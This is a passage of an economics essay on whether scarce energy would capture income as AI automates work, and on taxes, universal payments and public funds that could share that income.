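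Restrepo also proves that if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources, total wages would not fall below their level before AI, because some workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy and the machine economy can outbid it. Restrepo thinks this would do limited harm, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help people who own no land or power stations only if the owners shared the gains.

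### Energy as the weak link

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), gives a reason to expect large gains for whoever owns a scarce input. It treats production as a chain of tasks that are all necessary, so the scarcest one limits output however cheap the others become. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%, or less if other tasks are hard to replace with software. Making all mental work, a third of the economy, infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

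Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links are the source of scarcity and therefore "earn high returns". He is referring to talented people, and the model he built with Tonetti has no separate role for energy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, extends the idea to land, natural resources and energy production. It doesn't estimate what the owners of energy would earn.

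Jones and Tonetti's formula for income shares can give a rough answer, although applying it to energy is an inference that they do not make themselves:

energy's share of income = share today × (output growth ÷ energy growth)^((1 − σ) / σ)

Both kinds of growth are multiples, so 2 means a doubling. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can use other inputs in place of the scarce one. Energy's share stays constant if σ is 1, but if σ is lower, the share rises whenever energy supply grows more slowly than output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks across the whole economy. The table starts from an energy share of 5%, with no growth in energy supply.

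| Size of the economy | Energy's share if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as large | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Three times as large | 65% | 15% | 5% |

If σ is 0.3, the economy could never grow beyond 3.6 times its present size on today's energy supply, because energy would by then take all income. If the economy tripled, energy would cost 39 times as much relative to other goods. Electricity would rise from $0.14 to about $5.45 per kilowatt-hour, well above the price at which a worker paid $15 an hour is cheaper than the machine, so firms would go back to hiring people before the economy reached that size.

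A value of 0.3 may suit a sudden shortage, when a factory can do little except pay more or switch off. Over 20 years the factory can buy better motors and insulation, so the columns with higher values are a better guide to the long run.

High prices would also attract new supply. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests changing how Jones and Tonetti's model treats innovation. The model applies it to all tasks alike, although inventors have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Jones finds that computers' share of US income has fallen even though they are now everywhere, because their price dropped so quickly. If solar panels follow the same course, the owners of energy could end up with a smaller share of income than they have now.

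Trammell and Korinek confirm in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that a fixed input with no good substitute would eventually take nearly all income. They don't expect this in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, a share that isn't noticeably rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. A long period of high income for energy suppliers is therefore most plausible if automation spreads faster than companies can build power stations, and it would probably end as supply caught up.

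### Whether machines would outbid households

Owners of AI data centres can afford to pay far more for electricity than most households. An owner who leaves chips idle loses about $1 for every kilowatt-hour saved, so in a shortage would pay roughly that much to keep them running. At $1 per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for an average US home would cost about $10,500, compared with about $1,470 at $0.14. In a lasting shortage, the owner of a machine that did $15 of work an hour could afford to pay up to $3.20 per kilowatt-hour. At that price the home's annual bill would be about $34,000, which few families without wages could pay.

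Governments would probably step in well before that. Smith expects most of them to restrict AI's energy use, or tax its owners, if people's lives were at stake. This is convincing for a country that generates its own power and whose government answers to voters. Countries that import fuel have less protection, since their laws can't stop foreign buyers from outbidding them. Bangladesh and Pakistan were in this position during the 2026 fuel crisis. Smith's historical example is a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s and is thought to have been made worse by growing cash crops for distant buyers.

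Low wages need not mean poverty. Mechanize argues in an essay that living standards would rise sharply even as wages collapsed, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, also says that his forecast is about wages, not welfare. But many people have no investments, so how they fare depends on who owns the machines and the power supply.

Ownership of energy matters more when energy is scarcer. If energy income were 5% of today's world output and everyone in the world shared it equally, each person would get about $700 a year, before the cost of running the power stations. In the extreme case where the economy triples on today's energy supply and energy takes 65% of income, each person would get about $27,000 a year. A society with plentiful energy could leave power stations in private hands and still support people without wages if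 it shared the income from computing and robots. If energy were very scarce, the owners of power stations would control most of the economy's income.

### Proposals to tax or share the income

The most detailed proposals are in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). They define "rents" as any income from an investment above the normal return, which is the return needed to persuade someone to invest. Taxing rents doesn't discourage production. Their examples of assets that earn rents are unimproved land, rights to radio frequencies and unique datasets.

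The same distinction is useful for energy. A heavy tax on a solar farm's normal return would discourage people from building more of them and make energy scarcer. But a site with a grid connection that nobody can duplicate may earn much more than it cost, and a government could tax the excess without reducing supply. In practice the excess is hard to tell apart from a normal return, because a high profit may be a reward for taking a risk.

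According to *AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion about land in earlier work. They found that if land became the limit on production, real wages would fall and the owners of scarce resources would "absorb all the rents". Governments could tax those owners to support everyone else without reducing output, because the tax would not reduce the amount of land.

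Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in a post-labour economy where people still do most of the consuming. A family would pay tax on AI tutoring or a robot cleaner, but a bakery would pay none on the AI it used to make bread, because its customers would pay tax on the bread. Everyone would also receive an equal payment, which would make the system favour the poor. With a 20% tax, someone who spent $10,000 a year would pay $2,000 and someone who spent $1 million would pay $200,000.

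Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing computing equipment and robots directly only at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that don't contribute to human consumption. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. At that rate, $1 trillion of machines would yield $40 billion a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow.

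Others would act sooner or more directly. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips, but he would spend the money on AI safety. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the case for an immediate tax on computing rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

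Governments could also tax the electricity that machines use. A tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour on 25,000 TWh would raise $2.5 trillion a year, or about $300 for each person in the world. It would add only 35 cents to an hour of machine work, so it would save very few jobs. A tax of more than $3 might save many jobs, but there would be far fewer machines to tax.

Because nobody knows which input will be scarce, Korinek and Lockwood also recommend spreading ownership before wages fall. A government could set up a public investment fund whose returns go to citizens (a sovereign wealth fund) or give everyone shares in AI companies (universal basic capital). Their proposals concentrate on AI companies, but a fund could also hold power stations and land. It would have to buy these before investors expected a shortage, because after that their prices would already include the expected profits.
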